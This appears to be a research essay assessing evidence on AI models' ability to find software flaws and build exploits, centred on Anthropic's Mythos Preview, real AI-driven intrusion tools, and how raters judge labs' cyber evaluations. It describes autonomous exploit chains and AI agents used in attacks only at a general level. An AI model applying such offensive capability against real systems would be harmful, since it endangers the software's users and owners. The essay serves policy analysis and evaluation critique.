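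The number of flaws a model finds depends on how many are left. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws that current AI could find, and earlier tools have already found 19 of them. A model that can find all 20 will report only one new flaw. curl may be close to this case, since several AI scanners had reportedly checked its code before Mythos Preview did.

But a much better model should also find flaws that earlier tools could not. Either curl had few such flaws, or Mythos Preview missed them. The scan alone can't show which is true, but later work could. If another tool or a person finds a dozen serious flaws in the version that Mythos Preview scanned, Daniel Stenberg's low opinion of the model will look right.

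The two programs also differ in attack surface, the parts of a program that an attacker can reach with their own input. curl mostly moves data between a computer and a server. Firefox, as a browser, runs code from every page its user visits and also decodes images, video and fonts. It would therefore probably have yielded more flaws even if both programs had been equally well audited.

Mozilla's count is better evidence than a count from software that hadn't been scanned, because Mozilla had already used Opus 4.6 on Firefox. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Wiblin estimates that fixes rose from about 25 a month in 2025 to about 65 in February and March, when Mozilla ran Opus 4.6 in a new harness. The number then jumped to 271 with Mythos Preview. Wiblin concludes that the harness and the model both contributed substantially to the increase.

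Wiblin admits that this split is rough. Mozilla may have searched more of the code in April or spent more on it, and some flaws fixed in April may have been found in earlier searches. The 152 fixes outside the 271 were also six times January's total. Unless Mythos Preview found many of those too, something besides the model had changed.

The curl scan is weak evidence about false alarms as well. One real flaw in five reports is compatible with a true share of real flaws anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. The share of false alarms also tends to rise as real flaws in a program become rarer.

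Neither count measures skill at building exploits. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, according to Epoch AI, but said it had not found new kinds of flaw. Anthropic's 181 successes on Firefox came from a separate laboratory test with older flaws.

### The rise in CVEs at 21 organisations

Epoch AI also counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs of 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the numbers to grow, because a flaw can take a while to reach the public record.

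The same delay makes the April figure hard to interpret. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and some of the flaws recorded that month may have been found earlier by other means. A CVE count also depends on what software makers choose to record. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patched flaws in open-source projects but 230 CVE records. Without a comparison group of similar organisations that lacked Mythos Preview, nobody can say how much the count would have risen anyway.

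The largest problem is that Glasswing's credits and OpenAI's Daybreak programme put extra money into searching for flaws. The invented figures below show two ways the count could rise from 100 flaws to 362 if the 21 organisations spent five times as much on searching in May as they had in 2025.

| | If money mattered more | If the model mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, 2025 budget | 100 | 100 |
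| Earlier model, five times the budget | 250 | 145 |
| Mythos Preview, 2025 budget | 145 | 250 |
| Mythos Preview, five times the budget | 362 | 362 |

Epoch AI's count corresponds to the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both columns. The middle rows would show how much the model contributed, but filling them in requires an experiment.

A researcher could freeze several programs at one version each, including some that AI tools had already scanned heavily and some they had barely scanned. Mythos Preview and an earlier model would search each program with the same scaffold and computing budget. Experts would check the reports without knowing which model had produced them, and count the distinct, serious flaws that proved real. The researcher would then repeat the test at five times the budget.

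The experiment should also limit the experts' hours. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, both of which save people time. If the experts had unlimited time to check reports, a model that reported ten real flaws and a thousand false ones would score as well as a model that reported only the ten real ones.

### How much work do people still do?

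In May, the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that it had found 75 bugs with new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, when it usually finds five to ten a month. Elsewhere, it likened less than three weeks of work with these models to a year of penetration testing. Because Palo Alto combined the models' results, its figures don't show how much Mythos Preview added.

About 30% of the reports were false alarms, though the rate fell as Palo Alto adapted the model to its own systems. If the 75 are confirmed bugs, Palo Alto's staff would have read roughly 107 reports to get them, or about 1.4 per bug. By comparison, a tool with the error rates from AISLE's first experiment could produce hundreds of reports per real flaw.

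In a published guide to using such models, Cisco wrote that their claims about vulnerabilities are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". It got better results by making the system state each claim in a checkable form and then check it. XBOW, which sells AI-run penetration testing, called Mythos Preview extremely powerful at auditing source code but less so at validating exploits. It also found that the model sometimes overstated how much a flaw mattered in practice.

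These companies agreed that the models worked best with experienced researchers, so their accounts are poor evidence that anybody could defend a large company with Mythos Preview and no staff. The accounts are less informative about attackers, who already know how to exploit software and so won't face the same learning curve, as Palo Alto's chief product officer, Lee Klarich, pointed out.

Attackers also have less to check than defenders, who need an expert to read every report and must repair every real flaw without breaking the product. An attacker can run each candidate exploit on a copy of the target, discard the failures and keep one that works, so false alarms take up computing time rather than an expert's attention.

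XBOW's remark about validation is the most relevant to exploits. It suggests that the model is not equally strong at every kind of attack, but XBOW's tests concern websites, while Anthropic's strongest evidence concerns memory flaws in browsers and operating systems.

### Did later events support the sceptics?

Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (20 May 2026) concluded that the early alarm was "looking overstated". Governments had met with banks, and the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. Reuters found that security specialists had reacted in a more measured way, and some thought the wider response was overblown.

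That was a reasonable description of the first six weeks, when few people outside Glasswing could use the model. It is less accurate for the months since, in which evidence has come from both laboratories and real intrusions.

In May, Google had already reported finding a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI and planned to use on a large scale. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says in its headline that Google stopped the attack before it started, but Google wrote only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. AI's part in building the exploit was also Google's inference.

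In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported on tests with flaws that already had fixes. Mythos produced 18 crashes and eight distinct exploits from 21 Windows kernel flaws, and the slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours. It also used 18 Firefox security patches to build eight exploits that ran code. Most real attacks use flaws that already have fixes, because many organisations are slow to install updates.

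#### A rumour of a bug

By September, AI agents seemed able to find some flaws without a patch to study. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a maintainer of the programming language OCaml whose AI agents found a security issue from a rough description alone, before the public fix was out. The developer Simon Willison commented that open-source projects may need a new way of handling unfixed flaws.

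Knowing where to look helps, as it did in the experiments with cheap models. An attacker who hears that a project is fixing something in its login code no longer has to search the whole program.

This is still one person's experience, and Schneier's post does not give the model, the cost or the number of attempts. The maintainer writes about finding "the exploit", which may mean a working attack or only the flaw. A maintainer also knows the program's code well and can quickly recognise a correct answer, so an outsider with the same rumour might have needed longer.

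#### Five attack chains

On 27 October, Anthropic published much stronger evidence about exploits. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased research model built in the laboratory over several months. Anthropic reported the flaws to the software makers before publishing, and all the flaws now have fixes. The details below come from The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026).

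| Target | What the attack achieves | What it needs | Record of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | A visit to a malicious page | Chrome 156, 20 October |
| Safari | Reads data from other sites where the user is signed in | A visit to a malicious page | Apple update, 29 June |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The phone itself and a USB connection | No public record found; Anthropic says Google fixed it |
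| Windows | Crashes a server and keeps it down | A server that answers HTTP/3 web requests | CVE, patched in April |
| Linux | Takes full control of a server without a login | A server that accepts multipath TCP connections | CVE, patched on 15 October |

Within seven months, the Chrome and Linux attacks had overcome the limits behind two objections raised in April. Anthropic had run its Firefox test without the browser's process sandbox, but the Chrome attack combined four flaws to escape the sandbox of an ordinary installation. Mythos Preview had failed to exploit Linux kernel flaws over a network, but the later model succeeded.

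The other three attacks are less severe. The Safari and Android attacks expose data, and the Windows attack only causes crashes. The Linux attack needs a networking feature that a server may not use. None of the five shows that a model can break into any computer its user chooses.

Outsiders can confirm from the patches, and from Apple's and Google's credits to Anthropic, that the flaws were real, but not how much of the work the model did. Anthropic wrote that the attacks took "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but it did not list what people did at each step or name the model. Google's release notes credit some of the Chrome fixes to an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude", which could describe almost any split of the work between them. The public record of the Windows flaw credits no one with finding it.

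The five attacks also provide little evidence about Mythos Preview, since a different model built them. They are stronger evidence for Anthropic's April prediction that such skills would keep improving than for its April figures.

#### AI systems in real intrusions

In November, Google reported that attackers were already using AI to write exploits. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google's researchers found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent. The system read software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed, wrote attacks for computers that lacked them and tried the attacks out, without a hacker directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims. Its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

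Google described two other systems. Attackers used one, CAIRN, in intrusions against targets including the US aerospace sector, and used the other to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. Arghire (2026) adds in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that both state-backed groups and criminals are adopting such systems.

Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator of exploit_agent had broken into. The stolen data shows the operator had some success, but the server also held tools for breaking into accounts, so some of the data may have been stolen without AI-written exploits. Without a count of attempts and victims, nobody can calculate a success rate or compare it with the operator's earlier results.

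John Hultquist, the chief analyst in Google's threat intelligence group, partly supported the sceptics. He said attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". That describes AI increasing the speed and volume of attacks, with little sign so far of widespread AI-built zero-days.

An FBI advisory from the same week, quoted in *FBI Issues Global FLASH Advisory Warning About Cyberattacks Amid Widespread Outages* (Laila, 2026), describes a similar pattern. The FBI says that various attackers have used ARTEX, a free AI tool for penetration testing, since at least August, and that some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It says the tool lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once.

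This is the most direct official statement that novices gain from AI in real attacks, but the passage does not give the number of victims or a comparison with attacks by people without the tool. An attacker can also get privileged access with a stolen password, so the three-hour figure does not show that anyone developed an exploit.

Both warnings concern particular operations and don't establish how much exploitation has risen overall.

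### What does the absence of a disaster prove?

Some sceptics argue that if Mythos Preview were as dangerous as Anthropic said, the world would have noticed by now. Wiblin, answering a critic on X who made this argument in the spring, did not think the absence of disasters was strong evidence of exaggeration. In his view, safeguards might be working, most breaches might still be hidden, criminals might be slow to change their habits, or Mythos Preview might be so far ahead of other models that attackers had nothing like it.

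The less access attackers have to a model, the less the absence of a visible disaster counts against claims about what it can do. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that Anthropic's claims were accurate or exaggerated. With access restricted, they put the chance of a visible disaster by November at 10% if the claims were accurate and 2% if they were exaggerated. When no disaster comes, their confidence in the claims should fall only from 50% to 48%. If anyone could have used the model freely from April, they might raise the first chance to 60% and leave the second at 2%. Their confidence should then fall to 29%.

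The argument from restricted access has weakened since August, when the release of GLM-5.3 gave anyone access to a model that can build some complete exploits. A year of little visible harm after that release would be better evidence that such skills are less dangerous than Anthropic feared. But four months is a short time for criminals to build new tools around a model, and the FBI's account suggests that some began using AI agents at about that time.

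Months with few reported breaches may have had others that went undetected, because spies try not to be noticed and a company may learn of a theft long after it happened. The public heard of the 2025 espionage campaign only because Anthropic could see what the hackers were doing with Claude. When a group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer has no such record.

A visible disaster doesn't prove that AI caused it, either. Over more than a week in November, a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights and problems at several banks affected Americans. Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, reports that US officials found no evidence of a coordinated or malicious cause and traced the flight problems to an upgrade of old equipment. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) also reports the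 officials' denials. The headline of Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026) presented the FBI advisory as contradicting the officials, but the passage Laila reproduces is about ARTEX and doesn't mention the outages.

Sceptics were right about some of the more dramatic language. In an explainer video in April, Wiblin described Mythos as an AI that could break into almost any computer on Earth. He later withdrew the claim, because an AI that can find serious flaws in every major system can't necessarily combine enough of them to break in. iPhones, for instance, are so well protected that only the best state-level attackers have demonstrated remote break-ins.

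Defences may also have prevented some of the harm. The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that organisations can largely control the threat from AI agents with established security measures. Hultquist's remark partly supports them, since updating a computer protects it from attacks on the flaws that the update fixes. But companies often have to test an update and schedule downtime before installing it, and in the June tests Mythos built even its slowest Windows exploit in less than six hours.

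## How do the groups that rate AI companies judge the evidence?

Policymakers and journalists who can't check a developer's evidence often turn to groups that rate the companies based on their documents. The Future of Life Institute grades safety practices, and the French non-profit SaferAI grades written promises. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined whether companies' test results supported the companies' conclusions. None of these raters tests whether a model can build an exploit.

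### How the Future of Life Institute sets its grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. They then gave the evidence to seven outside experts in AI research and governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

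Each expert assigned grades from A to F in their areas of expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades secret.

The area called risk assessment covers six questions:

- Does the company test for dangerous abilities?
- Does it explain how it got the model's best performance?
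- Does it run human uplift trials?
- Do outsiders review its tests?
- Can outsiders test the model before release?
- Does it reward people who report ways around the model's safeguards?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral failed. On the institute's scale, a C means a company's assessments are partial, vary in quality and have little outside input.

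The index reports that no company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model assessed. It describes earlier trials with older Anthropic and Google models, all of which concerned biology. It doesn't mention Meta's older hacking trial with 62 Meta employees.

It also reports that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and the appendix gives no example at any of the nine companies. This kind of review checks the company's own work, unlike outside tests of a model, such as AISI's.

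Outside testers also work under the companies' terms. OpenAI told the institute that the longest continuous access it gave any tester before a release was between two and three weeks. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from that period, and the company has the final say on what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind pays its testers and publishes its own summary of their findings. Both companies say payment never depends on the results.

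### What the index says about cyber tests

The appendix lists the tests that each company described for its flagship model:

| Company and model | Cyber tests listed | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Cybench, CyberGym and the Firefox exploit test; a network attack run by AISI | Roughly as capable as Opus 4.6; no formal threshold |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench, a cyber range and an open-ended search for flaws in hardened software; tests by Irregular, AISI and CAISI | High, but below Critical |
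| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 challenges on separate skills, and a newer set of complete attacks; outside tests | Reached the alert threshold, but not level 1 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Knowledge questions, capture-the-flag and real-world challenges, and tests of tricking people; tests by Irregular | Moderate risk |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Cybench and a set of knowledge questions | No risk level given |
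| Z.ai, GLM-5 | CyberGym, but not as part of a risk assessment | None |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Cloud's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 | None mentioned | None |

The table does not include Mythos Preview, so the C+ does not cover Anthropic's April claims. Most of the listed tests also don't isolate exploit development. Anthropic's Firefox test, CVE-Bench and OpenAI's open-ended search come closest.

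In the index, each expert gave a company one grade for risk assessment, which covers biology, AI research, deception and manipulation as well as cyber, so there is no separate cyber grade. The published comments on risk assessment don't single out any cyber test for praise or criticism.

A large improvement in the evidence about exploits might therefore barely change a company's grade. If every expert weighted the six risk-assessment indicators equally, a company that went from an F to an A on uplift trials would gain two-thirds of a point for risk assessment, on a scale where an A is worth four points. Its overall score would rise by only 0.11.

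The grading scale also mixes the quality of a company's tests with the danger of its model. The description of an A includes state-of-the-art tests and independent review, but also "no serious harm potential". Read literally, this means a company with excellent tests could miss an A because those tests showed that its model was dangerous.

### SaferAI's study of safety frameworks

In the March 2026 version of a SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% on one where its coverage is exemplary.

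Stelling and colleagues grouped their criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Within each part, they gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four parts, in that order, and its overall score of 34% was the highest of the twelve companies. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere 8%, the lowest. The median was 18%.

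These scores look very low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a framework that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 51%, so most companies could improve a lot just by copying their peers.

Vague thresholds are one of the main weaknesses. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities. Most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". With such a threshold, a company could call the same test result either safe or dangerous.

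Some cyber thresholds have become less precise. Google DeepMind's framework once had two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks, but version 3.0 replaced them with a single, less specific definition. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber tests. The final version, released in August 2025, dropped those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that such changes may not reflect a company's internal practice, but if the company doesn't explain them, outsiders can't tell.

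Even when a threshold is fairly concrete, people can disagree about whether it has been met. Meta scored highest for describing how harm might happen. One of its scenarios is a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network, either for much less than criminals charge or "in a short amount of time", which Meta doesn't define.

The study measures what companies promise, not whether they keep their promises or whether the promises are any good. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for having a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic came first even though the policy the study scored, version 2.2 from May 2025, set no threshold for cyber operations. Anthropic released a newer version in February 2026, after the scoring was finished.

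SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42's scores were generous. The Future of Life Institute's readers can't check individual experts' grades in this way.

### Which result would change a company's conclusion?

AI Lab Watch scores companies on actions that Stein-Perlman thinks they should take. In a July 2025 copy of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 13% for sharing information about risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the site was last updated in September 2025, so its scores don't cover Mythos Preview.

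Stein-Perlman's more lasting contribution is an argument about how companies interpret their tests, in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). At the time, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using test results to argue that most of their models were not dangerous. Stein-Perlman objected that they usually didn't say which results would have made them conclude that a model was dangerous.

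Suppose a company reports that its model solved 70% of a set of hacking challenges and concludes that the model is safe. If the company had said beforehand that 80% would be dangerous, outsiders could ask whether that limit was sensible. But if it would have called the model safe even at 100%, the test had no effect on its conclusion.

Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but did not say what score would be sufficient. One of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of those challenges without using the internet. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, but it didn't state its limits either.

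Anthropic considered attacks on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, a key indicator of catastrophic cyber risk. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of Anthropic's three ranges. Anthropic reported only that the newer Claude Opus 4 generally did better on all three. Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4's results must have been high and could not see how Anthropic had ruled out dangerous abilities.

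One reader defended high limits by arguing that tests leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as remembering what happened over a long task, so a model could score well without being dangerous. That may be true, but a company should still state its limit and explain it.

The same question applies to claims that a model is dangerous. Anthropic did not say in advance what Firefox score would count as a leap in exploit development, so readers had to decide whether 181 successes, nearly all using the same two flaws, were enough. But the problem is smaller here, because a working exploit is evidence of ability even if nobody set a target beforehand.

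### Weak elicitation

Stein-Perlman also argued that companies often tested their models badly. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, for example by giving it suitable tools and enough attempts. When elicitation is weak, a model may fail because of problems a real user could fix, such as lacking a tool, stopping early or putting a correct answer in the wrong format.

Meta's cyber tests are Stein-Perlman's most striking example. Meta had concluded from low scores that its model lacked dangerous cyber abilities. When other researchers repeated some of the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still agreed with Meta that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown this.

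The number of attempts alone can change a score substantially. When Google DeepMind recalculated its score on a test of AI research to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in 15% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in eight attempts about 73% of the time. Counting several attempts is reasonable for exploits, because an attacker needs only one working exploit.

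Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, since the companies published too little for a systematic study. The examples show that large errors can happen, but not how often.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so it is a much stronger objection to claims that a model is safe than to claims that it can build exploits. If Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview poorly, the model would be more dangerous than Anthropic reported. But a company can still exaggerate a new model's improvement by testing the older model less well. That is why the extra instruction file Mythos Preview received in ExploitGym matters, even though its successes there were real.

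### Have test reports improved since 2025?

The companies' arguments began to change within months. Stein-Perlman reported that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying their most powerful models might have dangerous biology abilities. They could no longer argue that those models were too weak to be dangerous, so they had to show that their safeguards worked.

OpenAI has improved the most on cyber. In February 2026 it published three minimum benchmark scores for High. These address part of Stein-Perlman's objection, because a lower score would have ruled High out, but they don't establish what would be enough to confirm it.

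OpenAI was clearer about GPT-5.5. According to the index's appendix, OpenAI rated the model below Critical because it could not independently build complete, working attacks on hardened real-world targets. When a later model, Astra, built such attacks, OpenAI rated it Critical. OpenAI had named the missing ability and changed its conclusion when a model showed it, as Stein-Perlman had wanted.

Google DeepMind's explanation is less informative. According to the index's summary, the company reasoned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber ability had increased but had not reached level 1, which restates the conclusion without explaining it. Anthropic mainly compared Opus 4.7 with earlier models and acknowledged that leading models had saturated nearly all of its capture-the-flag tests.

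Several companies now also say more about elicitation. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a computer with standard attack tools and reports whether the model solved a hacking challenge at least once in 12 attempts. Meta allowed up to 30 attempts at each Cybench challenge and let its model install extra software. Outsiders can use these details to criticise the elicitation or try to improve it, though the details don't prove that it was good. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral disclosed nothing about elicitation.

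*From Claim to Check*, a 2026 audit, examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 model developers. It found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of the claims, or about 13, using the information released with them. Common problems were ambiguous wording, missing details about the method, and lack of access to what outsiders would need to check the claims. The audit has no comparable figure for 2025, so it can't show whether claims have become easier to verify.

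### How far can readers trust the ratings?

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also can't always tell a company that does poor work from one that does good work and keeps it private. Its survey of the companies helps a little, but the companies write their own answers, and four of the nine didn't reply.

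The index's introduction states as fact that Mythos found thousands of zero-days and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, sometimes for under $50 per run. Its only source is Anthropic's own technical account, so repeating the claim gives it more authority without adding any independent evidence.

The wording also goes beyond that source. Carlini and colleagues gave the $50 figure for the single run that found the OpenBSD flaw, not for building an exploit, and they never claimed a working exploit for each of the thousands of flaws. The institute's introduction mentions events from late June, so it could have used Anthropic's May figures, most of which came from outside security firms. A reader could easily mistake the passage for independent confirmation.

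The raters aren't fully independent of one another either. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence when it grades safety frameworks, and it draws on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. The institute's own experts set the grades, but a mistake in the shared evidence could appear in several ratings.

When the raters disagree, they are often measuring different things, so anyone who quotes a rating should say what it measured. SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework made more explicit promises about modelling risks and monitoring released models. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the institute also ranked Google DeepMind higher.

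Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its experts share that concern. One panel member, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, whose general counsel in February publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. But because it keeps individual grades secret, outsiders can't check how much any one expert affected a company's result.

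Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls and whose workings anyone can examine. Other people can indeed test an open model, but Mistral could also have published cyber tests of its own, and it published none.

The ratings still have some use despite these weaknesses. A C+ for risk assessment justifies asking for more evidence before relying on a company's word, especially when it says a model is safe. But it is a poor reason to reject a finding that others can check, such as the OpenBSD flaw, which was real regardless of Anthropic's grade.

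Z.ai is the clearest example of the difference between how well a company assesses risk and how capable its models are. It received an F for risk assessment in July. In August it released GLM-5.3, which outside researchers have since used to build working attacks. The F was a judgement on how well Z.ai had assessed the danger of its models, and was not a sign that the models were weak.

The institute could make its next index more useful by asking each company for the number of attempts, the failure rate and the amount of human help behind its main claim on exploit development. It would still have to trust the answers, but these figures are harmless to disclose, so a company that refused would find it harder to justify that by citing secrecy.

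## Who gains from overstating or understating what AI can do?

The rating groups have to take companies' reports on trust, yet almost everyone who describes AI's hacking ability has something to gain from how they describe it. Anthropic was selling access to Mythos Preview when it announced how dangerous the model was, and some of its critics were selling alternatives.

### Developers can gain either way

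An alarming claim also advertises a product, because a company whose model can break into software can sell that model to people who defend software. It can bring political influence too. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) write that the US Treasury Secretary and the then chair of the Federal Reserve gathered leading banks in April to discuss Mythos. They add that the announcement led even relatively laissez-faire officials to consider requiring approval before a frontier model's release. Such rules would cost Anthropic money, but a small rival would find them harder to afford.

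Anthropic also has a financial interest in AI hacking tools made by others. RunSybil, a startup whose agents hack companies' software to find weaknesses, raised $40 million about three weeks before the Mythos launch. *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire* (Goldman, 2026) lists a fund from Anthropic and Menlo Ventures among the investors.

A weak result can also save a developer money, since a model that stays below a threshold needs fewer safeguards. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because a team that is happy with a low score has little reason to spend another month on elicitation.

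### Agencies, security chiefs and vendors

Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, said in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that security chiefs and vendors have a "rational incentive" to point out severe consequences, even if they privately expect much less harm. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, added that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Officials are in a similar position because people remember a failure to warn of a disaster for longer than a false alarm, though neither Swire nor Martin was talking about government agencies in particular.

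An honest official would also warn early. Let M be the cost of failing to warn of a disaster, and F the cost of a false alarm. A warning is worthwhile when the probability of disaster, p, is high enough:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed disaster is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the official should warn whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A bare warning therefore gives the public very little information about how likely the disaster is. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly warned about AI that "The timeline is not years, it is months". That sentence, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, gives no probability. The NCSC's "highly likely" is more useful because it stands for a range of probabilities.

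People don't always follow these incentives. Martin, who once ran an agency that issues such warnings, called Mythos "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world.

Vendors can profit from alarm or from reassurance, depending on what they sell. Fortune (2026) reported that a startup called A, which uses AI to break into its customers' systems before criminals do, had raised $37 million. It said the timing, so soon after Mythos, was hard to miss. In August, Corma raised $60 million to build AI models for defence. Forlini (2026), in *Corma raises $60 million from Sequoia*, introduced the deal by describing a dangerous new era for cybersecurity.

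David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, which sells tools for protecting software, was more reassuring. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, that companies already have many known flaws they don't fix. He thinks a model that finds more of them changes little. That is a fair point about finding flaws, but it doesn't account for the greater danger unfixed flaws pose when exploits for them become easier to build.

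### AISLE and Bruce Schneier

AISLE competes directly with Anthropic. The Next Web's *Avast’s former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* reports that AISLE sells a scanner called Snapshot to banks and defence contractors and claims it is ten times as cost-efficient as Mythos. AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, has worked with Anthropic, according to FinTech Global's *AISLE emerges from stealth with AI-native cyber platform* (2025).

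In June, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Mythos, and AISLE used this as a sales argument. In *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort told customers that they could run AISLE's system on their own hardware, where no single provider could switch it off. Fort also claimed that AISLE matches Mythos at finding zero-days. The evidence was a count of CVEs. AISLE and Anthropic each had three in FreeBSD, and AISLE had five to Anthropic's one in OpenSSL's April release.

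The projects' own maintainers confirmed those flaws, so they are real whatever AISLE's motives. But they don't show that the two systems are equally good, because nobody outside the companies knows how much code each one searched or what it spent. Fort concedes that Anthropic may not have looked everywhere in OpenSSL. The post also leaves out the many flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox.

Fort says AISLE doesn't claim to match Mythos at writing exploits. An admission like this in a sales pitch is more believable than a boast, though it did AISLE little harm, since AISLE doesn't sell exploits.

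Bruce Schneier helped publicize AISLE's work, and AISLE quotes him in return. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the launch "very much a PR play" and wrote that AISLE had replicated Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models. In February, Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, had praised AISLE's results and written that AI was changing cybersecurity faster than expected. Fort's post quotes that remark but omits the next sentence, where Schneier says that attackers will use the ability too.

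An online commentator wrote that LinkedIn lists Schneier as an adviser to AISLE. The public record does not confirm this. Neither Schneier's posts about AISLE nor Fort's post mentions such a role, and Schneier on Security's *About Bruce Schneier* doesn't list one. But that list may be incomplete, since it also omits Nametag, a security company that has announced Schneier's appointment to its advisory board.

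If the report is true, Schneier should have disclosed the role when citing AISLE's results. The results would be no weaker, because AISLE published the transcripts and other people have rerun its scanner. Schneier's opinions also don't closely follow AISLE's interests. The April post that cited AISLE also said that the new models write effective exploits without human involvement. According to Schneier on Security, the essay with David Lie said that its criticisms were not an indictment of Anthropic.

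Schneier's interviews are less consistent. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026) summarises an April interview in which he said many smaller models were just as capable. By May, he was calling Mythos both real and marketing, according to Schneier on Security's *Bruce Schneier, Claude Mythos* (2026).

### Was the April launch marketing?

The launch worked as publicity. Within days, OpenAI announced that it had a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that was too dangerous for general release. Schneier presumed that OpenAI wanted some of the attention, which would suggest that it also thought calling a model dangerous was good advertising.

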